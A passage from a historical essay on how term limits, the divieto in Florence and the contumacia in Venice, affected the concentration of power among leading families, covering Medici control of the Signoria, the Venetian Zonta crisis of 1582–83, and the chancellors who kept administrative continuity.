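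It is hard to say how typical this was. O'Connell's volume counts about 720 unexcused refusals, resignations, expulsions and disqualifications, about 3 per cent of the elections from 1438 to 1490, and concludes that historians have exaggerated how often nobles shirked. But Kohl and colleagues point out that clerks did not always note a refusal, so the true share was probably higher. Venice also kept passing laws on the subject. In 1490 the Great Council multiplied the penalties by five, and in 1531 the Council of Ten had the notary keep a separate book in which every man wrote, in his own hand, whether he accepted.

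Some evidence suggests that the gaps themselves put men off accepting posts. Rando, drawing on Queller's later research, gives as one reason for refusing a post that it tied a man down for the whole term and the contumacia afterwards. This is surprising if the gap barred him only from the office he had just left. It makes more sense if the gap also barred him from similar offices, as it did after 1432, or if he hoped to make a career in one kind of post.

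More often, men refused or resigned because a better post had become available. They could give up one post to take another without paying a fine, and O'Connell counts 584 cases of this. In 1471, when the list of vacancies was read in the Great Council, officeholders in the hall caused an uproar as they rushed to resign so that the nominators could consider them for the vacant posts.

Contarini may have reasoned similarly. In January 1456 he paid a fine to avoid a seat on the Council of Ten, and at the end of March he became a savio grande. He could not have held both offices, and a seat on the Ten would have lasted until late September. The register does not record his reason.

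The contumacia did not apply to senators, yet between 1438 and 1456 an average of 18 men a year refused or gave up one of the Senate's sixty seats. Some may have preferred another office, and others could already attend the Senate because of a post they held. The contumacia therefore probably explains only a small part of the refusals of other offices.

It is harder to find anyone who took an office to start a gap, but some men took one as protection from other offices. Salmini notes that members of the Querini Stampalia family repeatedly got themselves elected procurators of St Mark in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries to escape expensive postings abroad. A procurator held his post for life and could not normally serve as a governor or ambassador.

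## Did the divieto keep a few families from ruling Florence?

The divieto prevented any one man or set of brothers from sitting in the Signoria for long. It is less clear that this kept a few families from ruling, and historians disagree about whether a few families did rule.

### More names for the same seats

Herlihy wanted to use his database to challenge the usual description of Florence as an oligarchy. In a passage that Brown University quotes, he wrote that the number of citizens seeking office rose "continuously, even spectacularly" from the early fourteenth century to the late fifteenth, while the population fell drastically. He asked how the number of men in high office could keep growing under regimes that most historians called oligarchic. He died before finishing the book in which he planned to answer this question.

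The scrutinies support him. The approved list for the Signoria grew from fewer than 345 men in 1343, in a city of nearly 100,000, to 2,084 in 1433, when the population was around 40,000. Some of those names belonged to boys, but the change is far too large for that to explain it. Herlihy's files also included 33,895 entries from a list of men seen for the Tre Maggiori for the first time between 1349 and 1478, or about 260 a year. (His successors gave this list a low priority because someone had compiled it in the late seventeenth century.)

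But the number of seats did not grow. At 54 places a year, giving everyone on the 1343 list one turn would have taken about six years, compared with about 39 years for the 1433 list. A man approved in 1433 therefore had a much smaller chance of serving than one approved in 1343.

Even so, many men served. Kent (1975), in *The Florentine Reggimento in the Fifteenth Century*, cites the historian Anthony Molho's count of the Signoria's members from 1410 to 1419. Molho counted 318 men from 214 families in the major guilds and 115 men from 108 families in the minor guilds. These 433 men filled 540 places, so at least 326 of them served only once in the decade.

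### The case for an oligarchy

Florentines called the ruling group the *reggimento*, and usually meant the men approved for the Tre Maggiori. Kent and Klapisch-Zuber agree that this group grew. But established families took most of the new places. More than 300 families from the major guilds had men on the list of 1433, and only about two dozen of them had fewer men listed than in 1411. Klapisch-Zuber cites Gene Brucker's figures for the quarter of Santa Croce, where the ten leading families' share of approvals rose from 20 per cent in 1391 to 31 per cent twenty years later.

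| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants per man approved for the Signoria | About 300 (1343) | About 19 (1433) |
| Years needed to seat the whole list once | About 6 (1343) | About 39 (1433) |
| Minor guildsmen among those approved | 35% (1382) | 16% (1433) |
| Share of the five leading families in Vipera, one of the sixteen gonfaloni | 21 of 30 (1382) | 91 of 119 (1453) |

Newcomers had very little chance of winning approval. In the seven gonfaloni whose 1433 lists mark the *benefiziati* separately, Kent found that 230 of the 1,029 *benefiziati* were approved, compared with six of the 452 men who had no such family connection.

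The leading families changed over time, though. In the gonfalone of Unicorno, the Bartoli went from one approved man in 1382 to 27 in 1453, while the Ardinghelli fell from five to one and the Gucci disappeared. The chronicler Benedetto Dei discussed giving Florence a closed ruling class like Venice's. He named 150 families for it and admitted that another 150 then in government would have to give up their place.

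Whether 300 families make an oligarchy depends partly on how oligarchy is defined. Becker, writing about the century after 1282, warned that neither oligarchy nor popular government ever existed in Florence in pure form. Historians usually estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 men were politically active around 1400, but Brucker thought the number was closer to 1,000 or 1,200, because most of the men qualified for the city's councils were also qualified for the Signoria.

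### Influence without office

Giovanni Cavalcanti, a chronicler who had seen the government councils of the 1420s, complained that Florence elected many men to office but few to the government, and that more went on in private studies than in the palace. Most modern historians accept this as accurate for the years 1382 to 1434, according to *Florentine politics and the ruling class, 1382-1407*.

Some of this influence was open. The Signoria often summoned citizens to advise it, in meetings called the Consulte e Pratiche. These citizens did not have to hold office, and Klapisch-Zuber notes that some avoided it. Kent looked at who spoke most often in the years before 1434 and listed 64 men as an inner circle, though she calls her selection method arbitrary. In most meetings, no more than about twenty people spoke, not counting the officials.

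The bar on relatives did not apply to these advisers. Kent's list includes Rinaldo and Luca degli Albizzi, both sons of Maso, and two sons each of Luigi Guicciardini and Domenico Giugni. The brothers in each pair could not be priors at the same time, but both could advise the priors year after year. Brucker concluded that the limits on holding office did little to restrict the influence of such men.

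Herlihy and his critics can therefore both be right. In a decade, hundreds of men served two-month terms in the Signoria, while a few dozen advised whoever was in office. But the advisers still needed a Signoria that would listen to them, and one chosen by lot could be hostile.

### How the Medici controlled the Signoria

That happened in 1434. The year before, a faction led by Rinaldo degli Albizzi had banished Cosimo de' Medici and held a new scrutiny, which excluded all but one branch of his family. But the faction combined the new purses with old ones going back to 1391 and kept drawing names by lot. At the end of August 1434 the draw produced a new Signoria. According to the statesman Neri Capponi, the regime distrusted nearly all of its members, even though it had put their names in the purses. They took office on 1 September and called a general assembly of citizens, which approved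 a special commission, or *balìa*. The commission met on 28 September, recalled Cosimo the next day, and then exiled Rinaldo.

The Albizzi faction had in effect lost power through a lottery, and the Medici took care to avoid the same risk. They held a new scrutiny and made new purses, but in many years the accoppiatori picked a small number of the approved names for each drawing of the Signoria, and the notary drew only from those. Florentines called this choosing *a mano*, by hand. The practice may be older than Medici rule. The registers of drawings lack the names of the Signorie chosen in October 1403, 1433 and 1434, and Brown University suggests that officials may have filled those seats by hand.

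Chance played a smaller part in the drawing when a purse held few eligible names. Suppose a quarter needs two priors from the major guilds and the purse holds four names. If one man is ineligible because his brother is in office and another because he owes tax, the other two are certain to get the seats, even though the notary still draws the slips in front of witnesses. The accoppiatori could easily find out about the brother and the debt beforehand. Nobody has shown that they fixed drawings in this way, but the divieto would have made it easier.

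The accoppiatori did not always have this power. Reviews in History's *A History of Florence, 1200-1575* mentions challenges to the regime in 1465–66 and 1478. During the first, the Medici's opponents restored drawing from full purses for less than a year. The second was the Pazzi conspiracy, in which assassins killed Lorenzo de' Medici's brother Giuliano in the cathedral, but Lorenzo escaped.

The regime generally changed the rules through a balìa, which included the men then sitting in the Tre Maggiori and many others. A balìa could act without the consent of the ordinary legislative councils. It could order a scrutiny, extend the powers of the accoppiatori or suspend a restriction on office. Its members could come from different parties. The balìa that acted against the Medici in 1433 had more than 200 members, including 13 friends of the Medici.

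The Medici also let many of their old enemies back into office. Kent counts 58 families involved in the proscriptions of 1434, and 37 of them later regained the priorate under Medici rule. Because the accoppiatori controlled the purses, the regime could decide when it was safe to readmit them.

In 1480 a balìa created the Council of Seventy, which took over some of the Signoria's powers. According to Brown University, the Pazzi conspiracy probably influenced the decision, and the new council marked a decline in the influence of the Tre Maggiori. The Seventy were to sit for five years, but the regime kept renewing their mandate, and they filled vacancies themselves. They also chose the foreign policy and finance committees from among their own members. A member of the Seventy could work on the same business for years, well beyond the two months after which a prior had to leave office.

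### Did the Medici suspend the divieto?

A balìa could have suspended the divieto, but the Medici seem to have mostly kept it for the Signoria. The best evidence comes from individual careers. Rivière's *Répertoire prosopographique du personnel politique florentin de décembre 1494 à mai 1527* (2005) lists the offices of 2,654 men active in government in those years, including many posts they had held earlier. In the families from the Acciaiuoli to the Alberti, there are 27 cases of a man returning to the Signoria. The shortest wait was 38 months. Guglielmo Agnolini waited that long twice, before his terms in November 1521 and March 1525.

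Most of these returns took place under the restored Medici after 1512, and four before the family's expulsion in 1494. Piero Alamanni left the Signoria at the end of 1480 and returned 44 months later. He later served the regime as ambassador to Milan and Rome, so it is unlikely to have kept him out as an enemy.

These careers fit a three-year gap for the Signoria under both the Medici and the republic. But there are only 27 cases, and some of these men would have waited over three years anyway because the purses held so many names. Carlo Bellacci's return after 30 months, in 1531, now looks more like an exception, perhaps one that the city's new Medici lord allowed. His earlier and even quicker return to the Sixteen may mean that the colleges had a shorter gap.

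The Medici had little reason to abolish the divieto, because it did not cover the positions they most depended on. The accoppiatori sometimes stayed in place for years. The Seventy and the men who attended the Pratiche had no compulsory gap. Cosimo served as Standard-bearer only three times, for a total of six months.

### Being seen as a favour

When the accoppiatori put only a few names in the purses, fewer men came up in the drawings, so fewer families gained the status that came from being seen. This could offend the people whose support the Medici needed.

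The regime responded by putting some names into the purses only so that they would be drawn. Kent takes this from Nicolai Rubinstein's history of Medici government. The safest names were presumably those of people who could not take a seat, such as the brother of a sitting prior or a five-year-old boy. The family gained standing without the regime giving up a seat.

By the end of the century, many more men had this status than had been approved in any surviving scrutiny of the previous hundred years. The favour came to matter more than the Medici could have intended, because the republic that replaced them used it to decide who could sit in its Great Council.

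### Allies who were not relatives

A bar on relatives can break up a party only if its members are related. In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) studied what held the Medici party together. They used Kent's later book on the family's rise to record marriages, business dealings, loans, patronage and friendships among 92 leading families. They then grouped families with similar marriage and business ties to outsiders, and compared these groups with the sides the families took in 1434.

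Families on the two sides were similarly wealthy. Counting all households that shared a surname as one family, the median family on the Medici side had 20,874 florins and the median family on the other side had 21,053. The sides differed in how their families were connected. The Medici's supporters had few ties to one another, and many could reach the rest of the elite only through the Medici. Of the families in that position, 93 per cent joined the Medici party. Of the remaining families that took a side, 82 per cent joined the opposition.

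The Medici also kept their marriages and business apart, marrying into old families from other parts of the city and doing business with newer families near home. Only 14 per cent of their marriages were within their own quarter, San Giovanni, compared with 59 per cent of their business ties. The Tornabuoni were the only family in the party with whom they had both kinds of tie.

Padgett and Ansell think this structure made the party easier to direct. On 26 September 1434, Rinaldo degli Albizzi summoned his supporters to a piazza to seize the government. Only some of them came, and while he tried to gather more, others drifted away. Many families in the opposition were of equal rank and had intermarried, and each could consult several others about what to do. The Medici's supporters mobilised immediately, although Cosimo was in Venice.

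The divieto could do very little against a party like this. It covered relatives through the male line, so it did not apply to a man's in-laws, business partners or debtors. It could keep two Medici from serving together, but a Signoria could consist entirely of their allies and still satisfy the rule.

The Medici party was also large enough to fill the Signoria in rotation. Padgett and Ansell count 42 families on the Medici side, and the median family in their network had nine households. That suggests around 380 households, while a Signoria with a three-year gap needed at least 171 men. Each quarter also had its own seats. The party was weakest in Santa Croce, where it had six families, or about 54 households, and needed at least 38 men to fill the quarter's two seats for priors. The real margin was smaller, because not every cousin was loyal and the party had to find minor guildsmen for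 two of the Signoria's nine seats.

The network covers the party only before it took power, and Kent's material covers active partisans better than families that stayed neutral. The evidence also doesn't show that the divieto pushed the Medici to find allies outside the family. Padgett and Ansell attribute the pattern to the workers' revolt of 1378, after which the old families closed ranks, and to the cost of the wars of 1424 to 1433.

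Later in the century the regime directly helped arrange such ties. Padgett and Ansell reuse Samuel Cohn's data on 14 marriages between elite families, all registered by Lorenzo de' Medici's personal secretary. Twelve joined families from different quarters.

### The republic of 1494 and the end of the bars

In November 1494 the Florentines expelled Lorenzo's son Piero, and from May 1495 elections in the Great Council replaced the lot. The new republic did without the Medici's committee for foreign policy. It kept short terms and, judging by the careers Rivière records, the gaps between offices, although from 1502 its Standard-bearer held office for life.

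A man could still spend much of his time in government by moving between boards. Agnolini, who belonged to a minor guild, became a prior in March 1509. He then joined the Eight, who were in charge of public order; the Conservators of the Laws, who checked officials' qualifications; and finally the Ten, who handled war. By the end of May 1511, he had been in office for 18 of the previous 27 months.

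Families could spread their members across offices in the same way. In early December 1511, four of the Acciaiuoli held office at once, one each in the Twelve, the Ten, the board for the public debt and the merchants' court. Two of them had a father called Piero and were probably brothers.

The advisory meetings continued too. Piero degli Alberti spoke in them 104 times between 1495 and 1512, though he spent only six months of that period in the Tre Maggiori. He also served on other boards, but his influence clearly did not depend on being a prior.

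The Medici returned in 1512 with the support of a Spanish army. They replaced the Great Council with smaller bodies and brought back the drawings, which their party now controlled. Another republic restored the Great Council in 1527 but fell after a siege in 1530. In April 1532 twelve reformers from the Medici party recognised Alessandro de' Medici as duke and abolished the Signoria and its two colleges, which ended the divieto for these offices.

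### How much the divieto contributed

Before 1434, the lot and the scrutiny probably did more than the divieto to spread office among individuals. A simple calculation helps to separate their effects. Suppose officials had drawn at random from the 1,069 men approved in 1411, put every slip back and ignored the divieto. If *N* is the number of names and *k* the number of seats, the expected number of different men who would serve is:

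*N* × (1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*k*)

This gives about 424 men for the 540 places in a decade. The actual number between 1410 and 1419 was 433. The comparison is rough, because officials also drew from older purses, some men had several slips, and a man who served probably used one up. But it suggests that a long list and an honest draw could have produced about as much turnover without a compulsory gap. A three-year gap by itself would have allowed as few as 171 men to fill those places.

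The gap probably mattered more where the list was short. About 185 of the men approved in 1411 belonged to the minor guilds. The same calculation predicts that 88 different men would fill the minor guilds' 120 places, but 115 did.

The bar on relatives also limited large families' share of seats, which the lot could not do because a family with more names in the purses was drawn more often. The Strozzi had 40 approved men in 1433, about one in eleven of the major guildsmen on their quarter's list. Kent notes that the divieto kept big families from taking seats in proportion to their numbers.

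The Council of the Commune, a legislative body that reserved some of its seats for magnates, gives some idea of what could happen without such a bar. Klapisch-Zuber found that in the quarter of Santo Spirito, the Bardi took 10 of the 34 magnate seats in 1382 and 19 of the 22 in 1422–23. The quarter had four such seats at a time, so several Bardi must have sat together. This is an extreme case, because few magnate families were left by then.

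Besides the divieto, large families faced a check in the scrutiny, where voters could hold their size against them. In 1484 Piero Guicciardini wrote that about 120 of the Altoviti were up for approval, and doubted that a quarter of them would pass.

After 1434 the divieto became more important for spreading office, because drawing names by lot no longer did much to spread it. The accoppiatori could choose which of the regime's supporters became priors, but they still needed enough eligible men to fill the seats while recent priors were barred. The Medici therefore had to share the honour widely among their followers. This may have suited them, since the divieto also kept any ally from staying in the Signoria long enough to build a following of his own.

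## Did the contumacia keep a small group from governing Venice?

The contumacia regularly forced even the most powerful Venetians out of their seats, but it did much less to keep them out of government. By the 1570s a few dozen nobles were holding other offices during their mandatory gaps, and many served in the Zonta, a body of fifteen additional members who sat with the Council of Ten.

### A seat without a gap

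Venice created the Zonta in 1355, when the Ten put the doge, Marino Falier, on trial and wanted other men to share the responsibility for executing him. Da Mosto writes that its members could only give advice at first, but gained a vote the following year. The Zonta had twenty members until 1529 and fifteen after that.

In the 1570s the Great Council elected the Ten, and the Ten proposed fifteen names for the Zonta. The Great Council voted on each name separately. This made it easy for the Ten to surround themselves with friends. The Great Council objected to the names ten times between 1509 and 1574, but the Ten could always resubmit the same list.

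A seat in the Zonta was valuable because the Ten's work had spread far beyond state security. Together the Ten and the Zonta negotiated with foreign powers, ran the mint, and appointed the boards that managed grain and salt. In 1573 they made peace with the Ottoman Empire and gave up Cyprus. Giacomo Fassina, in the Fondazione Giorgio Cini's *Studi Veneziani* (2008), quotes the patrician Giovanni Antonio Venier, who wrote that the Senate knew nothing about this peace and was still preparing for war.

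Historians disagree about whether members of the Zonta had to observe a gap. Da Mosto writes that they had to wait a year before returning. Martin Lowry, a historian who worked through the election registers, considers this a mistake, and he is almost certainly right. The registers show men returning to the Zonta year after year, and in 1582 the doge and his councillors proposed giving it a contumacia, which would have been pointless if it already had one. Da Mosto may have mistaken their proposal for a rule already in force.

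### How the leading men used it

In the ten annual rounds of elections from October 1572 to October 1581, the Great Council filled about 350 places in the Ten and the Zonta. Lowry found that more than 120 men were elected, but 28 of them took at least half of the places. Those 28 won a place about six times each on average, and the others about twice.

The men who sat with the Ten most often also tended to lead the College, as the records of six of them show:

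| Man | Elections to the Ten, 1572–81 | Elections to the Zonta, 1572–81 | Terms as savio grande, 1572–82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Gritti | 1 | 10 | 9 or 10 |
| Jacomo Soranzo | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Vicenzo Morosini | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Zuanne Michiel | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Marcantonio Barbaro | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Alvise Zorzi | 0 | 6 | 6 |

(Lowry gives both figures for Gritti's terms as savio grande.)

A savio grande had to wait six months after each term, so he could start at most ten full terms in a decade. Gritti and Jacomo Soranzo therefore served about as often as the rule allowed. They could spend much of the time between terms in the Zonta. Gritti returned to it repeatedly throughout the 1570s and until his death in 1582, and he also served once, briefly, on the Ten itself.

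Barbaro and Zorzi never sat on the Ten in these years, though each joined its meetings six times through the Zonta. A year on the Ten would have brought a mandatory gap, while the Zonta gave them access to much the same business without one. Francesco Bernardo joined the Ten in 1573, left almost at once to become a savio grande, and joined the Zonta before the end of the year.

Antonio Bragadin alternated between the Ten and the Zonta from 1571 to 1573. Lowry lists him as elected to the Ten itself in 1575, 1576 and 1577, although even a one-year gap should have ruled out at least one of these elections. The dates may be wrong, or the plague of 1575 may have made officials less strict. But Andrea Morosini, in his official history of the republic, reported that men had been taking offices before their gaps had ended.

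Jacomo Soranzo's younger brother, Zuanne, lived with him in the family palace and could take his place when he was away. In 1577–78 Jacomo gave up his seat in the Zonta for a senior post on the mainland. Zuanne joined the Ten in 1578, Jacomo returned to the Zonta in 1579, and Zuanne was back on the Ten in 1580. Between them, the brothers were savi grandi fifteen times in ten years. The ban on relatives serving together did not stop one brother from serving while the other waited.

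The Soranzo brothers may also have had an understanding with Paolo Tiepolo, another leading diplomat. Six times between 1577 and 1584, one of the brothers became a savio grande at the same election as Tiepolo, usually with a similar number of votes. In September 1582 Tiepolo had 209 votes for and 31 against, and Jacomo 203 for and 33 against. The two families could have been trading votes, but Lowry looked for a marriage or a shared business between them and found neither. The same senators may instead have thought well of both men.

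### How few men could have filled the seats

The Zonta added fifteen seats to the Ten, but with a one-year gap for the Ten, it raised the minimum number of men needed only from 20 to 25. The ten men waiting to return to the Ten could all sit in the Zonta in the meantime, so the same 25 men could have filled all 25 seats indefinitely. With a two-year gap for the Ten, the minimum would have been 30.

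The real number of men who served on the Ten and the Zonta in a year was much higher, usually between 40 and 50, because members kept leaving for the College or for embassies and the Great Council had to replace them. The highest figure Lowry found was 49, in 1570, and the lowest was 25, in the plague year of 1575.

This turnover counts in the Zonta's favour, because it let nobles of the second rank hear the state's most important secrets and perhaps discuss them more freely than in the Senate, where the savi spoke first. Tiepolo told the Senate in November 1582 that without the Zonta the Ten would become an oligarchy. He was not a neutral witness, having sat in the Zonta five times himself, but the Ten would certainly have been a smaller group without it.

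### The Great Council refuses to elect

By then the nobles' grievances against the Ten had been building for several years. In 1579 three nobles were accused of bribing the boys who handled the ballots to give them false golden balls, which would have made them nominators. The Ten pursued the case against one and dropped the charges against the other two, including a distant relative of Jacomo Soranzo. In 1581 the Great Council rejected Andrea da Leze, a procurator of St Mark, for the Zonta. The Ten responded by raising the number of procurators who could attend their meetings from three to four.

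On Ascension Day 1582 some young nobles fought a group of hired swordsmen on the Lido, and three of the nobles were wounded. The Ten heard the swordsmen, who reached them first, and turned away the nobles' relatives. One of the men in charge reputedly said that he and his colleagues were "so many kings". People were still talking about it in the autumn.

On 1 October the Great Council rejected three of the fifteen nominees for the Zonta. The Ten offered some concessions, such as excluding procurators from the Zonta, but the Great Council turned these down, and on later attempts it approved no one. The Ten met only three times in two months. Several of their nominees took other seats that autumn, and Tiepolo, Zuanne Michiel and Zuanne Corner became savi grandi.

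In December the doge, Nicolò da Ponte, and his councillors proposed a compromise. It would define which secrets the Ten could handle, confirm the Senate's control of spending, and give the Zonta the same contumacia as the Ten. Nobles could vote for, against or undecided. On 19 December, 620 voted in favour, 372 against and 447 undecided. Two days later, after a persuasive speech by Zuanne Soranzo, the clauses on secrets narrowly passed. The contumacia for the Zonta passed on 22 December, with 934 votes in favour, 338 against and 92 undecided.

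The new gap would have stopped a man from returning to the Zonta every year, as Gritti had done, but he could still have alternated between the Zonta and the Ten. If both bodies had a one-year gap, 30 men could still have filled all 25 seats. Twenty would have swapped between the two bodies every October without ever being out of office, while the other ten took turns in the remaining five seats of the Zonta.

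Nobody found out how well the gap would work, because the Great Council still refused to fill the Zonta. In January 1583 the council approved only Corner. In March it split 669 to 663 on a measure about when the Ten could keep information from the Senate. On 3 May it put the Senate in charge of the mint. By then the Zonta had effectively ceased to exist, though no decree had abolished it.

The same assembly approved a gap for the Zonta by a large majority and then would not elect anyone to the Zonta. This may be because its supporters and opponents could both accept a gap but wanted different things when it came to electing members. The compromise came from men who wanted the Zonta to survive and probably accepted the gap to save it, while nobles who disliked the Zonta had no reason to vote against limiting it. Personal dislike probably mattered too. Venier wrote of earlier disputes that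 nobles had often objected more to the men nominated than to the office.

### Who governed after 1583

The reform brought more people into important decisions. The Ten and the Zonta, with the doge and his six councillors, had 32 votes when everyone attended. The Senate now handled most of this business, and 179 men voted there on one of the reform measures in November 1582. Da Mosto adds that the Ten had to share their most secret affairs with the College and could no longer alter decrees of the Great Council. The pope's ambassador complained that he now had to conduct confidential negotiations in front of a crowd of young men.

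The savi grandi gained from this change, because the College still prepared the Senate's business, and the Senate seldom rejected its proposals. The offices that they filled before and after the reform show hardly any break:

| Savi grandi | October 1572–82 | October 1582–92 |
|---|---|---|
| Men who served at least six times | 10 | 12 |
| Terms they held between them | 71 | 86 |
| Number of them who had sat in the Ten or Zonta before the reform | 10 | 12 |

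(The first column uses the lower figure for Gritti.)

In the second decade, 46 men filled 167 places, and 26 of those men had sat in the Ten or the Zonta before the reform. Thirteen men held 91 of the places, or 54 per cent. The office needed a pool of at least twelve, so these thirteen were just enough to have run it by themselves.

Of the 28 men who had dominated the Ten and the Zonta in the 1570s, only six might have lost power because of the reform, and one of those became a procurator in 1584. Eight of the others became savi grandi in the ten years after the reform, and three more sat on the Ten. Nine had died before the reform or within a few months of it, da Ponte had become doge, and another had lost his post in 1580 for misusing public money.

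New men did not take over the more junior posts in the College either. Thirteen of the first twenty savi di terraferma, who mainly handled military affairs, had held the post before. New names became common only from 1586, and several belonged to sons or brothers of established savi. The most junior savi, whose office dealt with maritime affairs, were often leading politicians' sons who were learning the work.

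Fassina agrees with Lowry that authority stayed with a few wealthy families. Lowry goes further and suggests that the group in power was, if anything, smaller after the reform. This is plausible for government as a whole, because abolishing the Zonta removed about thirty places a year through which other nobles could have gained influence. The evidence is weaker for the College, which was probably about as concentrated as before, since its most frequent members served about seven terms each in both decades.

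### Why the same men kept winning

A contumacia made voters choose someone else for a while, but they could choose the same man again as soon as he was eligible. The leading families worked hard to make sure they did.

Venetians called electioneering *broglio*. Before an important vote, a candidate's relatives and friends met to sort the voters into supporters, opponents and those they might win over, and then tried to persuade the last group. Some nobles exchanged promises of votes and confirmed them with oaths. In 1588 Venice raised the penalties for illegal canvassing to a fine of 500 ducats and ten years' exile, and the patriarch, the head of the Venetian church, released nobles from these oaths. More laws followed in 1593 and 1596, so illegal canvassing had evidently continued.

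The Censors, who were responsible for fair elections, did little to stop nobles from breaking the rules. Between 1570 and 1600 they prosecuted ordinary citizens for betting on results and ballot boys for misconduct, but no nobles for breaking election rules. Censors were nobles too and would soon need votes. The first Censors, from 1517, seem to have enforced the rules more seriously, and Venice suspended the office in 1521.

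The cost of earlier posts also reduced the number of serious candidates. A noble usually had to serve as an ambassador or govern a major city before he became a savio grande, and by 1559 a governor might spend 5,000 or 6,000 ducats of his own during a term. Rich families could also support one another. Barbaro lived with Jacomo Foscarini, another frequent savio, and his son married Foscarini's daughter. The Zonta helped powerful men stay in government, but they could stay without it. Foscarini was a savio grande almost every year from 1580 until he died in 1602, and the Zonta no longer existed for most of that time.

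### Did a younger party win?

Many historians have described the events of 1582 and 1583 as one party's victory. Gaetano Cozzi, the most influential of them, argued that the "Young" broke the "Old" party's hold on the Ten. On this view, the Young wanted closer ties with France, more resistance to the papacy and a more open government, while the Old preferred neutrality and good relations with Rome. If Cozzi was right, the reform replaced one governing group with another, even if some of the same families remained.

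The French ambassador supports this account, writing in 1583 that the young were celebrating their escape from the "tyranny" of the Ten. But Fassina points out that his information was second-hand and that he never explained who belonged to this group or what else it wanted. The ambassador hardly mentioned the group again after the reform.

The votes do not look like a contest between two organised parties. In the last vote of December, 1,050 nobles supported the compromise and 148 opposed it, yet a few months later the assembly was evenly split. Fassina also finds that leading politicians took positions at odds with their supposed parties. Leonardo Donà, supposedly the leader of the Young, wrote to his brother from Rome, where he was ambassador, that unity mattered most and that he disliked extreme novelties. Da Ponte, another of the supposed Young, tried to save the Zonta. Alberto Badoer,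 whom Cozzi placed among the Old, helped propose taking appointments away from the Ten.

Several defenders of the Zonta had relatives in the church or were on good terms with the pope's officials. The two main speakers against it are harder to classify. Both came from old families, and both may have had a personal grudge, since the Ten had once fined one of them and, according to a hostile writer, the other's brother had been hanged for banditry. Neither seems to have gained much from the reform.

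Fassina's article mainly tests the theory of two parties, so it doesn't provide a second count of who held office. But it makes a hidden change of government less likely. If no organised party took over, the continuity in the College is easier to explain.

### Before and after the 1570s

Power in Venice was concentrated long before the Zonta's final decades. *Medieval Venice's Response to Globalization* (Puga, 2013) dates the dominance of a small group of very rich merchants from 1297, when the closure of the Great Council began. But that group used its power to decide which families could take part in politics, which is a different question from how offices circulated among the nobles already admitted.

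The diarist Marino Sanudo recorded two elections in which voters removed more of the leading men than they did in 1582. Both were for the Senate's sixty additional members. In September 1500, shortly after Venice had lost the Greek port of Modon to the Ottomans, the Great Council approved only 53 names and rejected thirteen men who usually won. In 1509, after the defeat at Agnadello, it approved 55 and rejected fourteen such men. Neither vote seems to have had a lasting effect on who governed.

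Ideally, historians would compare how often the same men held the main offices in the fifteenth century and in the 1570s. The database by Kohl and colleagues has some 70,000 records and covers more than a hundred noble families, but it stops in 1524. The registers behind it also have a fifty-year gap, from 1387 to 1437. Other lists fill part of this gap, mainly for governors, so a simple count of surnames would reflect which records survive as much as who held power.

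J. C. Davis, who studied the decline of the Venetian nobility, estimated that about a hundred nobles were enough to keep the important posts filled, including some forty who were waiting out a gap. The gaps therefore made the ruling group about two-thirds larger than the sixty or so men needed to fill the posts at any one time, but a hundred men were still less than 4 per cent of the Great Council at its largest. Among them, the men who served most often as savi had far more influence than the rest.

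The Ten later exceeded the limits set in 1583, and Venice had to restrict them again in 1628. Da Mosto writes that in the eighteenth century the State Inquisitors, a tribunal drawn from its members, absorbed most of the Ten's powers.

### Rule by a group and rule by one man

The contumacia was better at preventing one man from dominating Venice than at preventing a group from dominating it. A savio grande lost his seat every six months, however popular he was, and his rivals could take advantage of his absence. No Venetian family seized the state or gained the kind of control the Medici had in Florence.

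But Venice had other protections against a single ruler, and they applied even to the doge, who had no contumacia. According to Puga, in 1032 merchants ended the treatment of the office as hereditary. The Ten executed one doge in 1355 and deposed another, Francesco Foscari, about a century later. Doges also did not usually serve long. The database lists 28 newly elected doges between 1311 and 1523, or about one every eight years.

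Rivalry among the leading families also helped keep a small group from governing. Fassina notes that from 1414 until the early seventeenth century, none of Venice's 24 oldest noble families had a member elected doge, because newer families kept them out. The Soranzo, Morosini, Michiel and Zorzi were among the 24. Men from these families could lead the College year after year, but they could not become doge while the exclusion lasted.

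The leading men could also turn on one of their own. In 1584 the Ten convicted Jacomo Soranzo of passing on state secrets and intriguing to become a cardinal. They removed him as procurator and exiled him to Capodistria. Zuanne escaped arrest by one vote and did not become a savio grande again for eight years. This was a serious but temporary defeat for one of the most powerful families in Venice. A later Council of Ten pardoned Jacomo at the end of 1586, and Zuanne was a savio grande six times in the 1590s.

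## Who kept the knowledge when officeholders had to leave?

Both cities relied on paid officials who kept their posts while the officeholders they served changed. Bartolomeo Scala was first chancellor of Florence from 1465 to 1497 and served about 190 successive Signorie, because a new one took office every two months. Coluccio Salutati had held the post from 1375 to 1406. In Venice, the grand chancellor headed the chancery and held his post for life.

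Officials like these made short terms workable, but they also created a risk of expertise capture, in which control passes to the only people who know how to do the work.

Florence had adopted its short terms when officeholders needed to know much less. Gilbert (1965), in *Machiavelli and Guicciardini*, traces them to a time when the town was small and citizens shared office as a duty, so a short term meant that nobody neglected his own business for long. Florentines came to value short terms as a protection against tyranny only later. By then the priors were negotiating with kings and popes, but Florence had no ministers with responsibilities of their own. Boards made every policy decision collectively, and most of their members left office within months.

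### The Florentine chancellors

The chancellor wrote Florence's official letters and its ambassadors' instructions. *The Florentine chancellorship* (2009) describes two other sections of the chancery that worked independently of him. One notary drafted laws and recorded the votes on them, and another handled the Signoria's daily business. In 1437 Florence also split the chancellor's work between a first chancellor, who dealt with foreign states, and a second, who wrote to officials in the territories Florence ruled.

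Guidi (2016), in *The Florentine Archives in Transition*, calls the chancellors a "nucleus of continuity" in a government run mostly by amateurs. The paper uses instructions from 1498 to describe what happened when new priors took office, some of them for the first time. After the chancery staff swore an oath, the first chancellor explained the rules on official letters and gave the priors two strings, one for binding letters from abroad and the other for letters from Florence's subjects. The head of the legislative section then gave them a short handbook of the laws they had to observe.

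The chancellors knew what Florence had promised, to whom, and where to find the proof. Some of this knowledge was gradually recorded in their files. Around 1415 a notary compiled a partial inventory of the registers of laws, and in 1483 Scala started separate registers of diplomatic letters for the pope, the king of Naples and the duke of Milan, with another for everyone else. The inventory and registers made it easier for a newcomer to find a document, although he still needed to know that it existed.

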